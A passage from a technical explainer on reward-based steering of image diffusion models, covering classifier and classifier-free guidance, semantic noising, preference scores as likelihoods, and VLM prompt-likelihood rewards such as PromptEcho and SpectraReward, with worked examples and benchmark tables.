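The first factor is Gaussian, but the second can have any shape. Since x_next will land close to μ, the derivation replaces log p(c|x_next) with a straight line whose slope g is the gradient at μ. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line gives another Gaussian with the same variance and a shifted mean:

new mean = μ + b·g

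For one pixel with b = 0.01 and a slope of 5, the step moves 0.05 further toward the label. Dhariwal and Nichol multiply this shift by an adjustable factor, which has the same role as λ. The classifier has to work on noisy images during generation, a difficulty all such steering methods share.

A label probability cannot exceed 1, so this reward cannot exceed 0. Raising p(c|x) from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 3.9 to the reward, raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 0.7, and raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.01. At λ = 1, the reward therefore barely distinguishes a passable image of a cat from an excellent one. The reward also depends on the list of labels, since a classifier whose only labels are cat and dog must divide its probability between them even for a picture of a teapot.

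Text prompts don't fit this scheme well, because nobody can list every possible caption as a class. As Strümke and Langseth recount, Nichol and colleagues (2022) replaced log p(c|x) with CLIP's similarity between the image and the caption. That similarity lies between −1 and 1, so treating it as a log-probability would raise the odds of the best possible match over the worst by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The experimenter has to multiply the similarity by a tuned factor, and λ = 1 no longer has a special meaning.

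### A measurement with known noise

Photographic restoration comes closest to the ideal case. Let A(x) be what a device would record of the image x if it had no noise. For deblurring, A(x) is a blurred copy of x. For inpainting, which fills in a missing region, A(x) consists of the pixels outside the hole. If the device adds Gaussian noise of variance s² to each recorded number, then

r(x,c) = log p(c|x) = −‖c − A(x)‖² / (2s²) + constant

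This reward needs no training data, only a correct description of the device. It does not depend on anything that A removes. Two images that differ only inside the missing region get the same reward, so the base model alone determines how likely each one is.

A single pixel shows what the strength does. Suppose the base model's values for the pixel follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the device reads 2 with noise variance 0.5. Precision is the inverse of variance, and precisions add. The base model contributes 1 and the reading contributes 2, for a total of 3. The mean is the average of 0 and 2 weighted by these precisions:

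mean = (1×0 + 2×2) / 3 = 1.33, variance = 1/3 = 0.33

Doubling λ doubles the reading's precision to 4. The total precision becomes 5, the mean 8/5 = 1.6 and the variance 0.2. A reading with noise variance 0.25 would give the same result at λ = 1, so doubling λ is equivalent to halving the assumed noise variance. As λ grows, the pixel converges to the reading, including its noise.

The false claim matters when someone uses the spread of the restored images to measure uncertainty. At λ = 2, the central 95% of the tilted distribution runs from 0.72 to 2.48, but given this measurement, the true value lies in that range only 83% of the time. This should concern a doctor looking at a reconstructed scan, though it may not matter to a photographer. The same error occurs at λ = 1 if the formula uses half the real noise variance.

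### Similarity to a reference

The third kind of condition is a reference image that the sample should resemble. The reward −½‖φ(x) − z*‖² has the same form as the measurement reward, with the sample's CLIP embedding φ(x) in place of A(x) and the reference's embedding z* as the measured value. It is the log-likelihood of z*, treated as a noisy measurement of what the sample depicts, with noise variance 1 in each coordinate.

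No such device exists, so there is no true noise variance to look up, and the Bayesian argument for λ = 1 no longer applies. The strength λ is again a free choice, but 1/λ can still be interpreted as the squared deviation from the reference that one is willing to tolerate in each coordinate of the embedding. The strength applied to a preference score has no comparable interpretation.

### The reward implicit in classifier-free guidance

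A generator that works both with and without a prompt has a conditional-likelihood reward built in. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

log p(c|x) = log p(x|c) − log p(x) + log p(c)

The last term is the same for every sample, so the reward is log p(x|c) − log p(x) up to a constant. An image scores highly if it is much more probable with the prompt than without it. Ignoring the constant, an image that the prompt makes a thousand times more probable scores 6.9, and a plain grey square that is equally rare with and without the prompt scores 0.

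Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans proposed in 2021, relies on this identity. Strümke and Langseth explain how a single network learns both versions: training hides the caption from a random fraction of the examples. During sampling, the network evaluates each noisy image x_t twice, and the sampler combines the two scores (the directions in which the image becomes more probable):

guided score = score(x_t|c) + λ·[score(x_t|c) − score(x_t)]

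The bracket is the gradient of log p(c|x_t). Because the first term already includes the prompt, the obvious reading is that guidance tilts a conditional generator:

p(x|c)·p(c|x)^λ ∝ p(x)·p(c|x)^(1+λ)

Software often reports the guidance scale as 1 + λ. A scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, would then mean conditioning on 7.5 independent labellers all applying the prompt. For the three dog pictures with the tag "red hat", this formula gives the badly lit picture with the plainly red hat 93% of the probability, up from 44% without guidance.

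Samplers don't produce that distribution, even with a perfect network. At each noise level, guidance raises p(c|x_t) to a power, where p(c|x_t) is the average of p(c|x) over the finished images that could follow. The correct tilt would raise p(c|x) to the power for each image and then average. Suppose one noisy state leads with equal chances to images with p(c|x) of 0.9 and 0.1, while another always leads to an image with 0.6. With exponent 2, squaring before averaging gives the correct weights, 0.41 and 0.36, so the first state should get more weight. Guidance averages before squaring, which gives 0.25 and 0.36, so the second state gets more weight.

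The error is easy to compute for the single pixel. The table assumes exact scores, arbitrarily small steps and λ = 1 on top of the conditional distribution.

| Pixel distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, no guidance | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Exact tilt | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Guidance, sampler adds fresh noise at each step | 1.78 | 0.16 |
| Guidance, sampler adds no noise | 1.96 | 0.11 |

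Both guided samplers overshoot, and their outputs differ. No strength λ makes the exact tilt match the noise-free sampler's output, which has a mean of 1.96 and a variance of 0.11. The exact tilt with that variance has a mean of 1.78. The formula p(x)p(c|x)^(1+λ) is therefore useful for predicting the direction of the change, but it predicts the size poorly.

Jiao and colleagues regard the question of which distribution guidance samples from as open in general. They prove that guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x) compared with ordinary conditional sampling, whatever noise the sampler starts from. A perfect conditional generator that can produce every image in the base distribution has an average of 1/p(c), or 2.44 in the dog example. The worst matches dominate the average, since an image with p(c|x) = 0.01 contributes 100 and one with 0.9 contributes 1.1. The result therefore fits the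 common view that guidance mainly removes failures. Individual samples can still get worse, and the result doesn't imply that the average of log p(c|x) rises.

The guided update does follow from an explicit objective in distillation, where a one-step generator learns to imitate a slower diffusion model. *Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) combines the reward log p(x_t|c) − log p(x_t) with a KL penalty of weight β, both averaged over noise levels. The gradient of this objective is exactly the one developers already use when they distil with a guidance scale of 1 + 1/β. Setting λ = 1/β recovers the exponent 1 + λ. However, both the reward and the penalty compare noisy copies of the images, so the optimum need not be the tilted distribution of finished images. The theorem also covers only distilled generators. Luo also suggests that ordinary guidance is a kind of reinforcement learning from human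 feedback without training, but this is an analogy.

The subtraction works for any two diffusion models, not just the two halves of one generator. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2023) uses the difference between two models' outputs to define a reward that steers the first model into behaving like the second. If both models are exact, this reward is unique up to a constant. Real networks make errors, so the difference may not be the gradient of any function, and the team therefore trains a third network whose gradient approximates it as closely as possible. When they compared Stable Diffusion with a version modified to avoid harmful images, the extracted reward gave lower scores to pictures of violence and hate. Extracting this reward required no condition labels or comparisons between samples, but it did require an existing safer model.

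### Semantic noising

Karczewski and colleagues propose semantic noising, a method that combines the measurement formula with the embedding reward. Most steering methods need fine-tuning for each new reward or extra computation for each sample. Semantic noising needs neither for rewards that have a simple form in an embedding space.

The method adds noise to an image's embedding. For a precision γ, it forms

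a = γφ(x) + √γ·ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. This is a reading of φ(x) with noise variance 1/γ, multiplied by γ. Expanding the square in the Gaussian log-likelihood gives

log p(a|x) = −‖a − γφ(x)‖² / (2γ) + constant = a·φ(x) − (γ/2)‖φ(x)‖² + constant

because the term in ‖a‖² does not involve x. Conditioning on the noisy embedding a is therefore the same as tilting by a reward with a linear part, a·φ(x), and a quadratic part.

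During training, a comes from real images. Afterwards, the user can choose the reward by supplying any a and γ. Setting a = λz* and γ = λ rewards closeness to a reference with embedding z*. Setting a to a multiple of the weights of a linear predictor rewards whatever that predictor estimates. If all embeddings have length 1, as normalised CLIP embeddings do, the quadratic part is constant and only the linear reward remains.

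Other rewards need a linear approximation. Karczewski and colleagues show that if the true and approximate rewards are jointly Gaussian, the KL divergence between the distributions tilted by them is half the variance of their difference. A predictor that explains 75% of the true reward's variance thus removes three quarters of the divergence that would remain without steering. But the steering strength λ multiplies both rewards, so doubling it quadruples the remaining divergence.

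The sampler combines two noisy readings of the same quantity into one. Suppose that halfway through generation a noisy pixel has the value 1 with noise variance 1, and a measurement of the finished pixel gives 2 with noise variance 0.5. Together they are equivalent to one reading of 1.67 with noise variance 0.33. A denoiser is already trained to estimate a clean value from one noisy reading, so the sampler gives it the combined reading, and the step takes no more computation than usual. Earlier work had established this identity, and Karczewski and colleagues apply it to embeddings. Their image model generates a picture and its CLIP embedding together. They train it with independent noise levels for the two, because steering makes the embedding effectively less noisy than the picture.

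They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. This score is a linear function of the CLIP embedding, fitted to human ratings. Each row of the table averages 1,536 images from 24 classes. "Precision" is the share of images whose features lie close to those of a real photograph of the same class. Held-out real photographs reach 0.87. MUSIQ and NIMA are other aesthetic scores.

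| Method | LAION | MUSIQ | NIMA | Precision | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.71 | 4.18 | 4.38 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Semantic noising, λ = 3.5 | 5.37 | 4.73 | 5.09 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Best of 16 samples | 5.41 | 4.63 | 4.93 | 0.60 | about 5 |
| Reward gradients, λ = 3.5 | 5.47 | 4.36 | 4.69 | 0.56 | 3.8 |
| Resampling 16 candidates, λ = 1 | 5.46 | 4.66 | 4.97 | 0.60 | 4.8 |
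| Semantic noising, λ = 12 | 5.81 | 5.09 | 5.64 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Reward gradients, λ = 5 | 5.83 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 0.51 | 3.8 |
| Resampling 16 candidates, λ = 10 | 5.79 | 4.92 | 5.30 | 0.58 | 4.8 |

At moderate strength, semantic noising roughly matches the best of 16 samples in both LAION score and precision, with a sixteenth of the compute. Its higher MUSIQ and NIMA scores suggest that the gain doesn't come only from a quirk of CLIP. But all three predictors were trained on ratings from the same photography dataset, so their scores aren't fully independent evidence, and the images were not judged by people.

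Strong tilts lower the precision, which falls from 0.59 at λ = 3.5 to 0.51 at λ = 12, while the resampling method keeps 0.58 at nearly the same LAION score. They also make the picture match its generated embedding less closely. The cosine similarity between the embedding the model generates and the one CLIP computes from the finished picture is 0.82 without steering and 0.81 at λ = 3.5, but 0.72 at λ = 10. At λ = 10, the generated embeddings score about nine standard deviations above the average for their class, but the picture's own score does not rise to match, and even λ = 100 raises it only to 6.0. This is probably because strong steering gives the network inputs unlike any it received in training.

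It is hard to say how well strong tilts match their mathematical target. Karczewski and colleagues estimate the exact tilt by reweighting 1,024 unsteered samples per class, and the steered images match this estimate up to λ = 3.5. At that strength, the weights are so uneven that the samples carry only as much information as about 18 equally weighted ones, so the team doesn't check stronger tilts this way. Changing γ also visibly changes the pictures, though it shouldn't affect the target for normalised embeddings. This is another sign of trouble, and it meant the team had to tune γ as well.

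Results on existing text-to-image models are mixed. Stable unCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion, supports these tilts without retraining because it already accepts noisy CLIP embeddings. A strong tilt toward Klimt's *The Kiss* replaces the lighthouse in the prompt with the painting's couple. A tilt toward the average embedding of eight Klimt works keeps the lighthouse and adopts Klimt's style. Averaging shortens the embedding, so the team rescaled it to the length of a typical single embedding. Without rescaling, the tilt is equivalent to tilting toward all eight works at an eighth of the strength each, but in the team's tests it matched the style less closely than strong tilts toward single works did.

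Kandinsky 2.2 first generates an embedding and then a picture from it. With this model, tilting worked less well than averaging the generated embedding with a painting's embedding. Karczewski and colleagues paired 12 prompts with 12 paintings and checked whether automated scorers could match each picture to both its prompt and its painting. The scorers could do so for 48% of tilted pictures at the best strength, compared with 89% of pictures made by averaging. Tilted pictures tended to keep the prompt or copy the painting, but not both. In one example with a fox, most of the change happened between strengths of γ = 0.045 and 0.05. Tilting can only reweight what the generator already produces, and embeddings that combine a given prompt with a given painting's style may be rare there. Averaging creates them directly, although they are less typical of the generator's own embeddings.

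### Preferences written as likelihoods

The LAION score can count as either kind of reward. It was trained on human ratings, but semantic noising treats it as the likelihood of an invented measurement. Any preference score can also be treated as a conditional likelihood if the condition is an event such as "people approve of x", like the judge's acceptance in the dog example. Nuti and colleagues describe a version of this approach from reinforcement learning, which ties the reward to the log-probability of an event called optimality.

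The judge's chances of acceptance were exponentials of the scores. Another natural choice is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model:

p(approve | x,c) = σ(r(x,c)), so the new reward is log σ(r(x,c))

If x has score r, σ(r) is the chance that a person prefers x to a reference image with a score of 0. For very negative r, log σ(r) is almost equal to r, so the new reward behaves like the old one. For large r it levels off at 0, so once nearly everyone prefers the image to the reference, raising its score further barely increases the reward. Raising the score from −6 to −5 increases the reward by 0.996, while raising it from 5 to 6 increases the reward by 0.004.

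The drawback is that the constant the votes leave undetermined now matters, because it does not cancel out in σ(r). The three dog pictures, with preference scores of 1, 0 and −1, show the effect at λ = 1.

| Constant added to every score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| +5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The first row matches the ordinary preference tilt, and the last is nearly identical to the base model. Rewards that fit the same votes equally well can therefore steer the generator fully or barely at all. Developers would need a different kind of data to determine the constant, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single images, or votes against a fixed reference image.

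*PC-Diffusion* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) steers a generator with such a classifier. The classifier gives each image a score S between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the image's base probability by S. Only the classifier is trained on the Pick-a-Pic votes, while the generator stays frozen. In theory, multiplying by S is conditioning on approval at λ = 1.

In practice S isn't a probability of approval, because the training loss depends only on ratios of S and halving every score would leave it unchanged. The loss also multiplies the logarithms of these ratios by a large factor, proportional to the number of diffusion steps, so tiny differences in log S are enough to fit the votes. This may explain why the team used a guidance weight of 25,000 where the derivation has 1. At that weight, an image with S = 0.501 gains a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ in odds over one with S = 0.500. If S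 were a probability of approval, this weight would require 25,000 independent judges to all approve the image. More plausibly, the weight just restores the scale that the loss removed, so the experimenter still has to tune λ.

The evidence for the method comes from automated scorers rather than people. On two sets of prompts, its images scored higher on PickScore than those of plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 62% and 75% of comparisons. Against a version fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation, the figures were 57% and 51%, which is respectable for a method that does not fine-tune the generator. But PickScore and the classifier were both trained on Pick-a-Pic votes, so they may share the same errors.

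The conversion also works in the other direction. For another task, Wang and colleagues wanted images to follow sketches, edge maps and similar guides. They took photographs with their correct guides as the "preferred" examples and photographs with deliberately mismatched guides as the "rejected" ones. No human taste enters these pairs. If the mismatched guides are drawn at random, the best Bradley–Terry score for telling the two kinds of pair apart is

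r(x,c) = log [p(x,c) / (p(x)p(c))] + constant = log p(c|x) − log p(c) + constant

For a fixed condition, this is the conditional-likelihood reward, which is also the reward implicit in classifier-free guidance. Training with the same loss can produce a model of human preferences from people's votes or a likelihood from matched and mismatched pairs, so what a reward measures depends more on the comparisons in its training data than on the loss.

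## Scoring an image by how well a vision-language model predicts the prompt

Given an image x, a vision-language model assigns a probability to any text, not just to a fixed list of labels as a classifier does, so log p(c|x) is easy to compute even when the prompt c is new. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this likelihood to fine-tune image generators without collecting votes or training a reward model. Huang and colleagues call their version SpectraReward.

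### One pass through a frozen model

A VLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an image and the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes a caption one token at a time, but scoring an existing prompt is quicker because the whole prompt can go in at once. One pass through the network gives the probability of every prompt token c_t, given the image and the tokens before it. The network's weights are fixed and scoring involves no random sampling, so the same image and prompt always get the same score.

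The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole prompt, so their logarithms add up to log p(c|x). Both rewards then divide by the number of tokens T:

r(x,c) = (1/T) Σ log p(c_t | c_1, …, c_(t−1), x)

Suppose the prompt is "Two cats on a sofa", and the token probabilities for two images are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Image | Two | cats | on | a | sofa | Average log-probability |
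|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.74 |
| Five cats | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −1.28 |

The whole gap comes from the token "Two". The mistake need not affect later tokens, because the VLM predicts each one from the correct earlier words, not from its own guesses. Huang and colleagues saw much the same with real images. The probability of "Two" fell most when they replaced a picture of two cats with one of five, and the probability of "guitar" fell most when they replaced a guitar with a chair. They averaged over only four pairs of images, so this illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its reliability.

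VLMs learn to describe images by minimising a loss equal to the negative of this reward. Both teams therefore argue that the reward draws directly on what the VLM learned from its training data, without a new output layer or judging task.

The two versions differ slightly in the text around the prompt. Liu and colleagues put the request "Describe this image in detail." before it. Huang and colleagues add a similar request only for one family of VLMs, where it made the scores steadier. They also leave out the end-of-text marker, which often has a very low probability. A probability that is equally low for every image doesn't affect comparisons between images for the same prompt, so the marker can only do harm by varying from image to image. Leaving it out raised the score on GenEval, a benchmark of simple prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, from 88.5 to 89.5.

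### From reranking to training

The idea goes back at least to 2021, when Ding, Yang and colleagues built *CogView*, a generator that produces an image as a sequence of tokens. They then fine-tuned it with the order reversed, image first and text second, so that it could write captions. They used the average negative log-probability of the prompt, which they called the caption loss, to pick the best of 60 images. As they generated more candidates, the chosen images came closer to real photographs on FID, a statistical distance between two collections of images. Selecting by caption loss also gave a better FID than selecting by CLIP, though CLIP did better on the Inception Score, another automated measure of image quality.

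*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen et al., 2023) used almost the same score to match captions with images. The score became a training reward in June 2025, when *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards* (Hong, Zhang et al.) applied it to Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both interprets and generates images. In March 2026, *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li et al.) did the same for a similar model, X-Omni.

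PromptEcho followed in April and SpectraReward in July. Liu and colleagues describe theirs as the first method to use a VLM's loss directly as a reward for text-to-image reinforcement learning. This holds only for VLMs separate from the image generator, since Hong and colleagues and Pan and colleagues had earlier made each model score its own images. The two later studies matter mainly for their experiments, which cover stronger generators and compare prompt likelihood with other ways of getting a score from the same VLM.

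### What dividing by the length changes

In the cat example, the prompt is 15 times as likely given the correct picture as given the other (0.30/0.02). Tilting by the full log-likelihood at λ = 1 multiplies the correct picture's odds by 15, as Bayes' rule requires. Tilting by the average log-likelihood multiplies them by the fifth root of 15, about 1.7.

For long prompts the difference is large. If a prompt has 200 tokens and its log-likelihood is higher given one image than another by an average of 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), the total difference is 10 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. The averaged reward at λ = 1 raises the odds by 5%.

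In general, tilting the base model by the average gives a distribution proportional to

p(x)·p(c|x)^(λ/T)

which is the Bayesian posterior only at λ = T. No single strength is right for prompts of different lengths. At λ = 10, a 10-token prompt has its full Bayesian weight and a 300-token prompt has a thirtieth of it.

Averaging may still be sensible. Odds of 22,000 to 1 would be reliable only if the VLM's probabilities were extremely accurate, because a systematic error of 0.01 nats per token would change the odds by a factor of 7. The posterior is also the wrong target for a generator that already takes the prompt into account.

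In practice, dividing the reward by the prompt length T often has no effect. These studies mostly use group-relative reinforcement learning, which generates several images for a prompt and compares each image's reward with the group's average. Hong and colleagues and Pan and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, which cancels T because the standard deviation has been divided by T too. This step also removes any other scale, so a group of nearly identical images produces updates as large as those from a group with clear winners. Liu and colleagues only subtract the average, so the length still affects the size of their updates.

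Pan and colleagues use the exponential of the average log-probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It ranks the images for a prompt in the same order as the average does. For X-Omni, it was 0.045 at the start of training. With that geometric mean, the full probability of a 20-token prompt would be about 10⁻²⁷.

A small mistake in an image is hard to detect when the prompt is long because the log-probabilities of the other tokens also vary between images. Suppose a wrong count lowers one token's log-probability by 3.4 in a 200-token prompt. If each of the other 199 tokens varies with a standard deviation of 0.25, independently of the rest, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.5, which is about as large as the drop from the mistake. Huang and colleagues raise the concern that averaging over tokens could hide such a mistake. Averaging does reduce the drop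 to 0.017, but it shrinks the differences in all the other tokens by the same factor, so it cannot change which image wins.

They tried to reduce this problem by standardising the token scores across images before averaging, but the results were no better overall. Giving each token position its own standard deviation lowered the score from 84.3 to 82.1 on the long prompts of TIIF-Bench, where a GPT model checks whether images follow detailed instructions. Another variant used one standard deviation for all the tokens of a prompt. This only rescales the updates without changing how the images are ranked, yet the GenEval score fell from 89.5 to 88.5. Differences of about a point in these experiments may therefore have little to do with how a reward ranks images.

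### The language prior

Some prompts are easy to predict without any image. For example, "a dog on a beach" is more likely than "a beach on a dog". In Bayes' rule, the term log p(c), called the language prior, captures this effect. It is the same for all images made for one prompt, so it cancels when they are compared, both in the tilted distribution and in group-relative training. Huang and colleagues therefore don't correct for it.

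The prior does not cancel when the texts being compared differ, and it can then affect the score more than the image does. In one test by Lin and colleagues, a VLM had to pick a photograph's true caption from five, four of which had their words shuffled. It succeeded 99.5% of the time. When they replaced the photographs with random noise, it still succeeded 99.1% of the time, because the true caption was the only one in normal English.

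They also tested both directions on Winoground, a set of image and caption pairs that are easy to confuse. Removing an estimate of the prior raised the score for choosing captions from 36.3% to 44.3%. The score for choosing images stayed at 37.0% because the correction is the same for both images.

This weakens one of Pan and colleagues' experiments. They deleted the words for count, colour and position from their prompts, scored the same images again, and took the fall in rewards as evidence that the reward reflects such details. But a shortened prompt is a different text with a different prior, so its average could fall even if the image had no effect on the VLM's predictions. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem with the cats and the guitar by keeping the prompt and changing the image.

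Ding and colleagues call caption loss an absolute score that can be averaged across samples. These averages can be used to compare generators on the same prompts, since every generator's average contains the same priors. In their own comparison, CogView's images had a caption loss of 2.43, against 2.87 to 3.09 for three older generators, but the comparison is flawed because they had already used caption loss to select CogView's images. A fixed cut-off across different prompts would reject images simply because their prompts were unusual. Preference scores have a similar problem because votes leave a constant in the scores undetermined.

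### PromptEcho and long captions

Liu and colleagues started with about 100,000 images and had the VLM Qwen3-VL-32B describe each in 200 to 400 words. They used these captions as the training prompts, and they computed the rewards with the same VLM and the same request because VLMs phrase descriptions differently. However, the part of that difference shared by all images in a group cancels out, so the match may matter less than they suggest.

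They fine-tuned two recent open generators, Z-Image and QwenImage-2512, with eight images per prompt. This took about 100 hours for Z-Image and 200 for QwenImage-2512, on 32 GPUs. For the main test, they held back 2,000 captions and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge which of two images followed the caption better. The fine-tuned Z-Image beat the original in 61.5% of comparisons and lost in 34.7%. The fine-tuned QwenImage-2512 won 53.3% and lost 37.0%.

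This test favours the method somewhat, since the captions have the same source and style as the training prompts. The gains on public benchmarks, which use different prompts, are smaller but mostly consistent. On GenEval, Z-Image rose from 75 to 82. Matching attributes to the right objects improved most, from 59 to 73, followed by position (41 to 52) and counting (75 to 85). Both generators gained more on TIIF-Bench's long prompts than on its short ones, as one might expect after training on long captions. QwenImage-2512 lost about five points on the short prompts that combine attributes and relations.

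The team also applied the reward to lettering on advertising posters, using an internal generator. The condition c was a structured list of the text that should appear, sorted into categories such as titles and selling points, and the team instructed the VLM to read the poster's text. On 5,000 test cases, the share of posters with every character correct rose from 68% to 75% after training, as measured with Qwen3.5-Plus, which is from the same family as the reward model. The condition can therefore be whatever text the developer cares about, so the reward can exclude the rest of the picture.

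The reward may miss errors in lettering. When the VLM predicts a character, it is given all the correct preceding characters, so it may guess a badly drawn one from context. Liu and colleagues list subtle text errors among the cases where the reward may not work well.

### SpectraReward across five generators

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images. They generated 16 images per prompt and used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as the standard reward model. The table shows both studies' scores before and after fine-tuning with an external VLM. DPG-Bench tests long, dense prompts.

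| Study and generator | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEcho, Z-Image | 75 → 82 | 84.9 → 88.5 | 83.2 → 88.9 | 86.9 → 87.9 |
| PromptEcho, QwenImage-2512 | 74 → 79 | 84.9 → 85.5 | 83.3 → 86.5 | 87.3 → 87.5 |
| SpectraReward, BAGEL | 84.0 → 88.3 | 75.2 → 85.2 | 78.6 → 84.8 | 85.0 → 88.1 |
| SpectraReward, SD3.5-M | 79.8 → 85.7 | 74.0 → 84.4 | 73.2 → 84.6 | 84.6 → 89.2 |
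| SpectraReward, Z-Image | 81.9 → 91.0 | 86.6 → 92.3 | 86.0 → 93.1 | 86.5 → 88.9 |
| SpectraReward, Qwen-Image | 87.9 → 90.5 | 82.4 → 92.5 | 78.8 → 90.0 | 86.1 → 89.3 |
| SpectraReward, OmniGen2 | 81.2 → 87.7 | 77.4 → 82.2 | 77.4 → 77.9 | 82.8 → 87.2 |

Rows from the two studies are not directly comparable. Z-Image starts at 75 on GenEval in one study and at nearly 82 in the other, so the teams must have tested it differently. They also used different GPT models to judge TIIF-Bench. Within each row, the direction of change is clear, and it is the same for every generator and benchmark.

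To test whether such gains carry over between benchmarks, Huang and colleagues also trained SD3.5-M, a version of Stable Diffusion, directly on the GenEval score. It scored 92.8 on GenEval, compared with 85.7 when trained on prompt likelihood, but it did worse on all the other benchmarks. On TIIF-Bench's long prompts, for example, it scored 75.3, compared with 84.6 with prompt likelihood. Prompt likelihood seems to improve prompt-following in general, but to raise the score on any one test less than a reward built for that test would.

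The reward did not change BAGEL's score of 0.53 on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that rely on unstated world knowledge. When BAGEL first reasoned in writing about what the picture should contain, the reward raised the score from 0.70 to 0.74. This is consistent with the reward scoring only the words of the prompt. Once the reasoning has put the missing knowledge into words, a generator that follows text better can use it.

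### Generators that score their own images

A model that both interprets and generates images can supply its own reward. Hong and colleagues raised Janus-Pro-7B from 79 to 84 on GenEval this way, and Pan and colleagues raised X-Omni from 68 to 81. This works because such models can usually recognise mistakes in images that they can't avoid when generating them. Pan and colleagues also applied the method to a weaker version of X-Omni that interpreted images about as well but scored only 21 on GenEval. Its score rose to about 50, though it also had far more room to improve.

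In Huang and colleagues' experiments, BAGEL did about as well with its own rewards as with those from the best external VLM. Its own rewards led to a higher GenEval score (89.5 against 88.3) but slightly lower TIIF-Bench scores. Results were similarly mixed for OmniGen2, another model of this kind, when its own 3-billion-parameter VLM replaced the external 30-billion-parameter one. Its average over four scores was 84.9 with its own rewards and 83.7 with the external ones.

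Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's own interpreter suits its generator because the two share components and training data. BAGEL encodes images one way for interpretation and another for generation, and by default the reward used both encodings. When they used only the interpretation encoding, the GenEval score fell to 87.8, the same as with Qwen3-VL-8B, an external VLM of similar size. Much of the advantage over similar VLMs may therefore come specifically from using the generation encoding, which is the form in which the generator produces images.

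But sharing weights doesn't seem to be necessary. Hong and colleagues got better results when they trained two separate copies of Janus-Pro, one for interpreting and one for generating, and let each score the other's outputs.

### Asking the VLM for a verdict instead

A more obvious way to use a VLM is to ask it how well the image matches the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this with the same VLM, generator and training set-up they used for PromptEcho. The generator trained on the VLM's written scores did slightly worse than the original Z-Image, winning 28.0% of comparisons, losing 31.3% and tying the rest. They found that the VLM often gave every image in a group the same score, which left the generator no difference in scores to learn from.

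Coarse scores can also mislead. Suppose 15 of 16 images score 4 and one scores 5. If the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the image that scored 5 gets an advantage of +3.9 and the others get −0.26 each. If that image was misjudged, the error has the largest influence on the update.

VQAScore avoids coarse scores by using a probability. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) defines it as the probability that a VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the given text. This is a conditional likelihood of "Yes" given the image and a question containing the prompt.

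Huang and colleagues compared all three methods on BAGEL.

| Reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Prompt likelihood | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

The methods differ by much more than a point, and written scores do badly in both studies. One plausible reason for the weak result with "Yes" is that a single token has to summarise the whole prompt. If all 16 images contain the same error, "No" may be the correct answer for all of them, and the remaining differences in probability may have little to do with how the images differ. Prompt likelihood still reflects which image gets the other details right.

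The table's results may not hold for VQAScore in general, however. The prompt-likelihood figures come from the run in which BAGEL scored its own images, and a VLM trained more heavily on answering questions might give more useful probabilities of "Yes". *GenAI-Bench* (2024) also found that choosing the image with the highest VQAScore from three to nine candidates raised human ratings of prompt match more than the other selection methods it tested. But training a generator is a harder test of a reward than choosing among finished images, because training exploits the reward's errors much more.

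### The comparison with HPSv3

Huang and colleagues also report that prompt likelihood beats the preference reward HPSv3. BAGEL scored 89.5 on GenEval with prompt likelihood and 83.4 with HPSv3, but the two runs also used different training algorithms. DVReward splits the prompt into separate questions for a VLM to answer. The table includes it because Huang and colleagues tested it with both AlphaGRPO, which the HPSv3 run used, and AWM, which they used for their main results.

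| Reward | Algorithm | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | AlphaGRPO | 83.4 | 78.5 | 77.1 |
| DVReward | AlphaGRPO | 85.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| DVReward | AWM | 88.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| BAGEL's own prompt likelihood | AWM | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| BAGEL's own prompt likelihood | FlowGRPO | 85.3 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

Switching from AlphaGRPO to AWM raised DVReward's GenEval score by 3 points and its TIIF-Bench scores by more than 4. These gains equal about half of prompt likelihood's lead over HPSv3 on GenEval and more than half on TIIF-Bench. HPSv3 might gain more or less than DVReward from the same switch, but no run used HPSv3 with AWM. When both rewards use the same algorithm, prompt likelihood leads DVReward by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. This is a good result for a reward that needs no list of questions, but the advantage is much smaller than the comparison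 with HPSv3 suggests.

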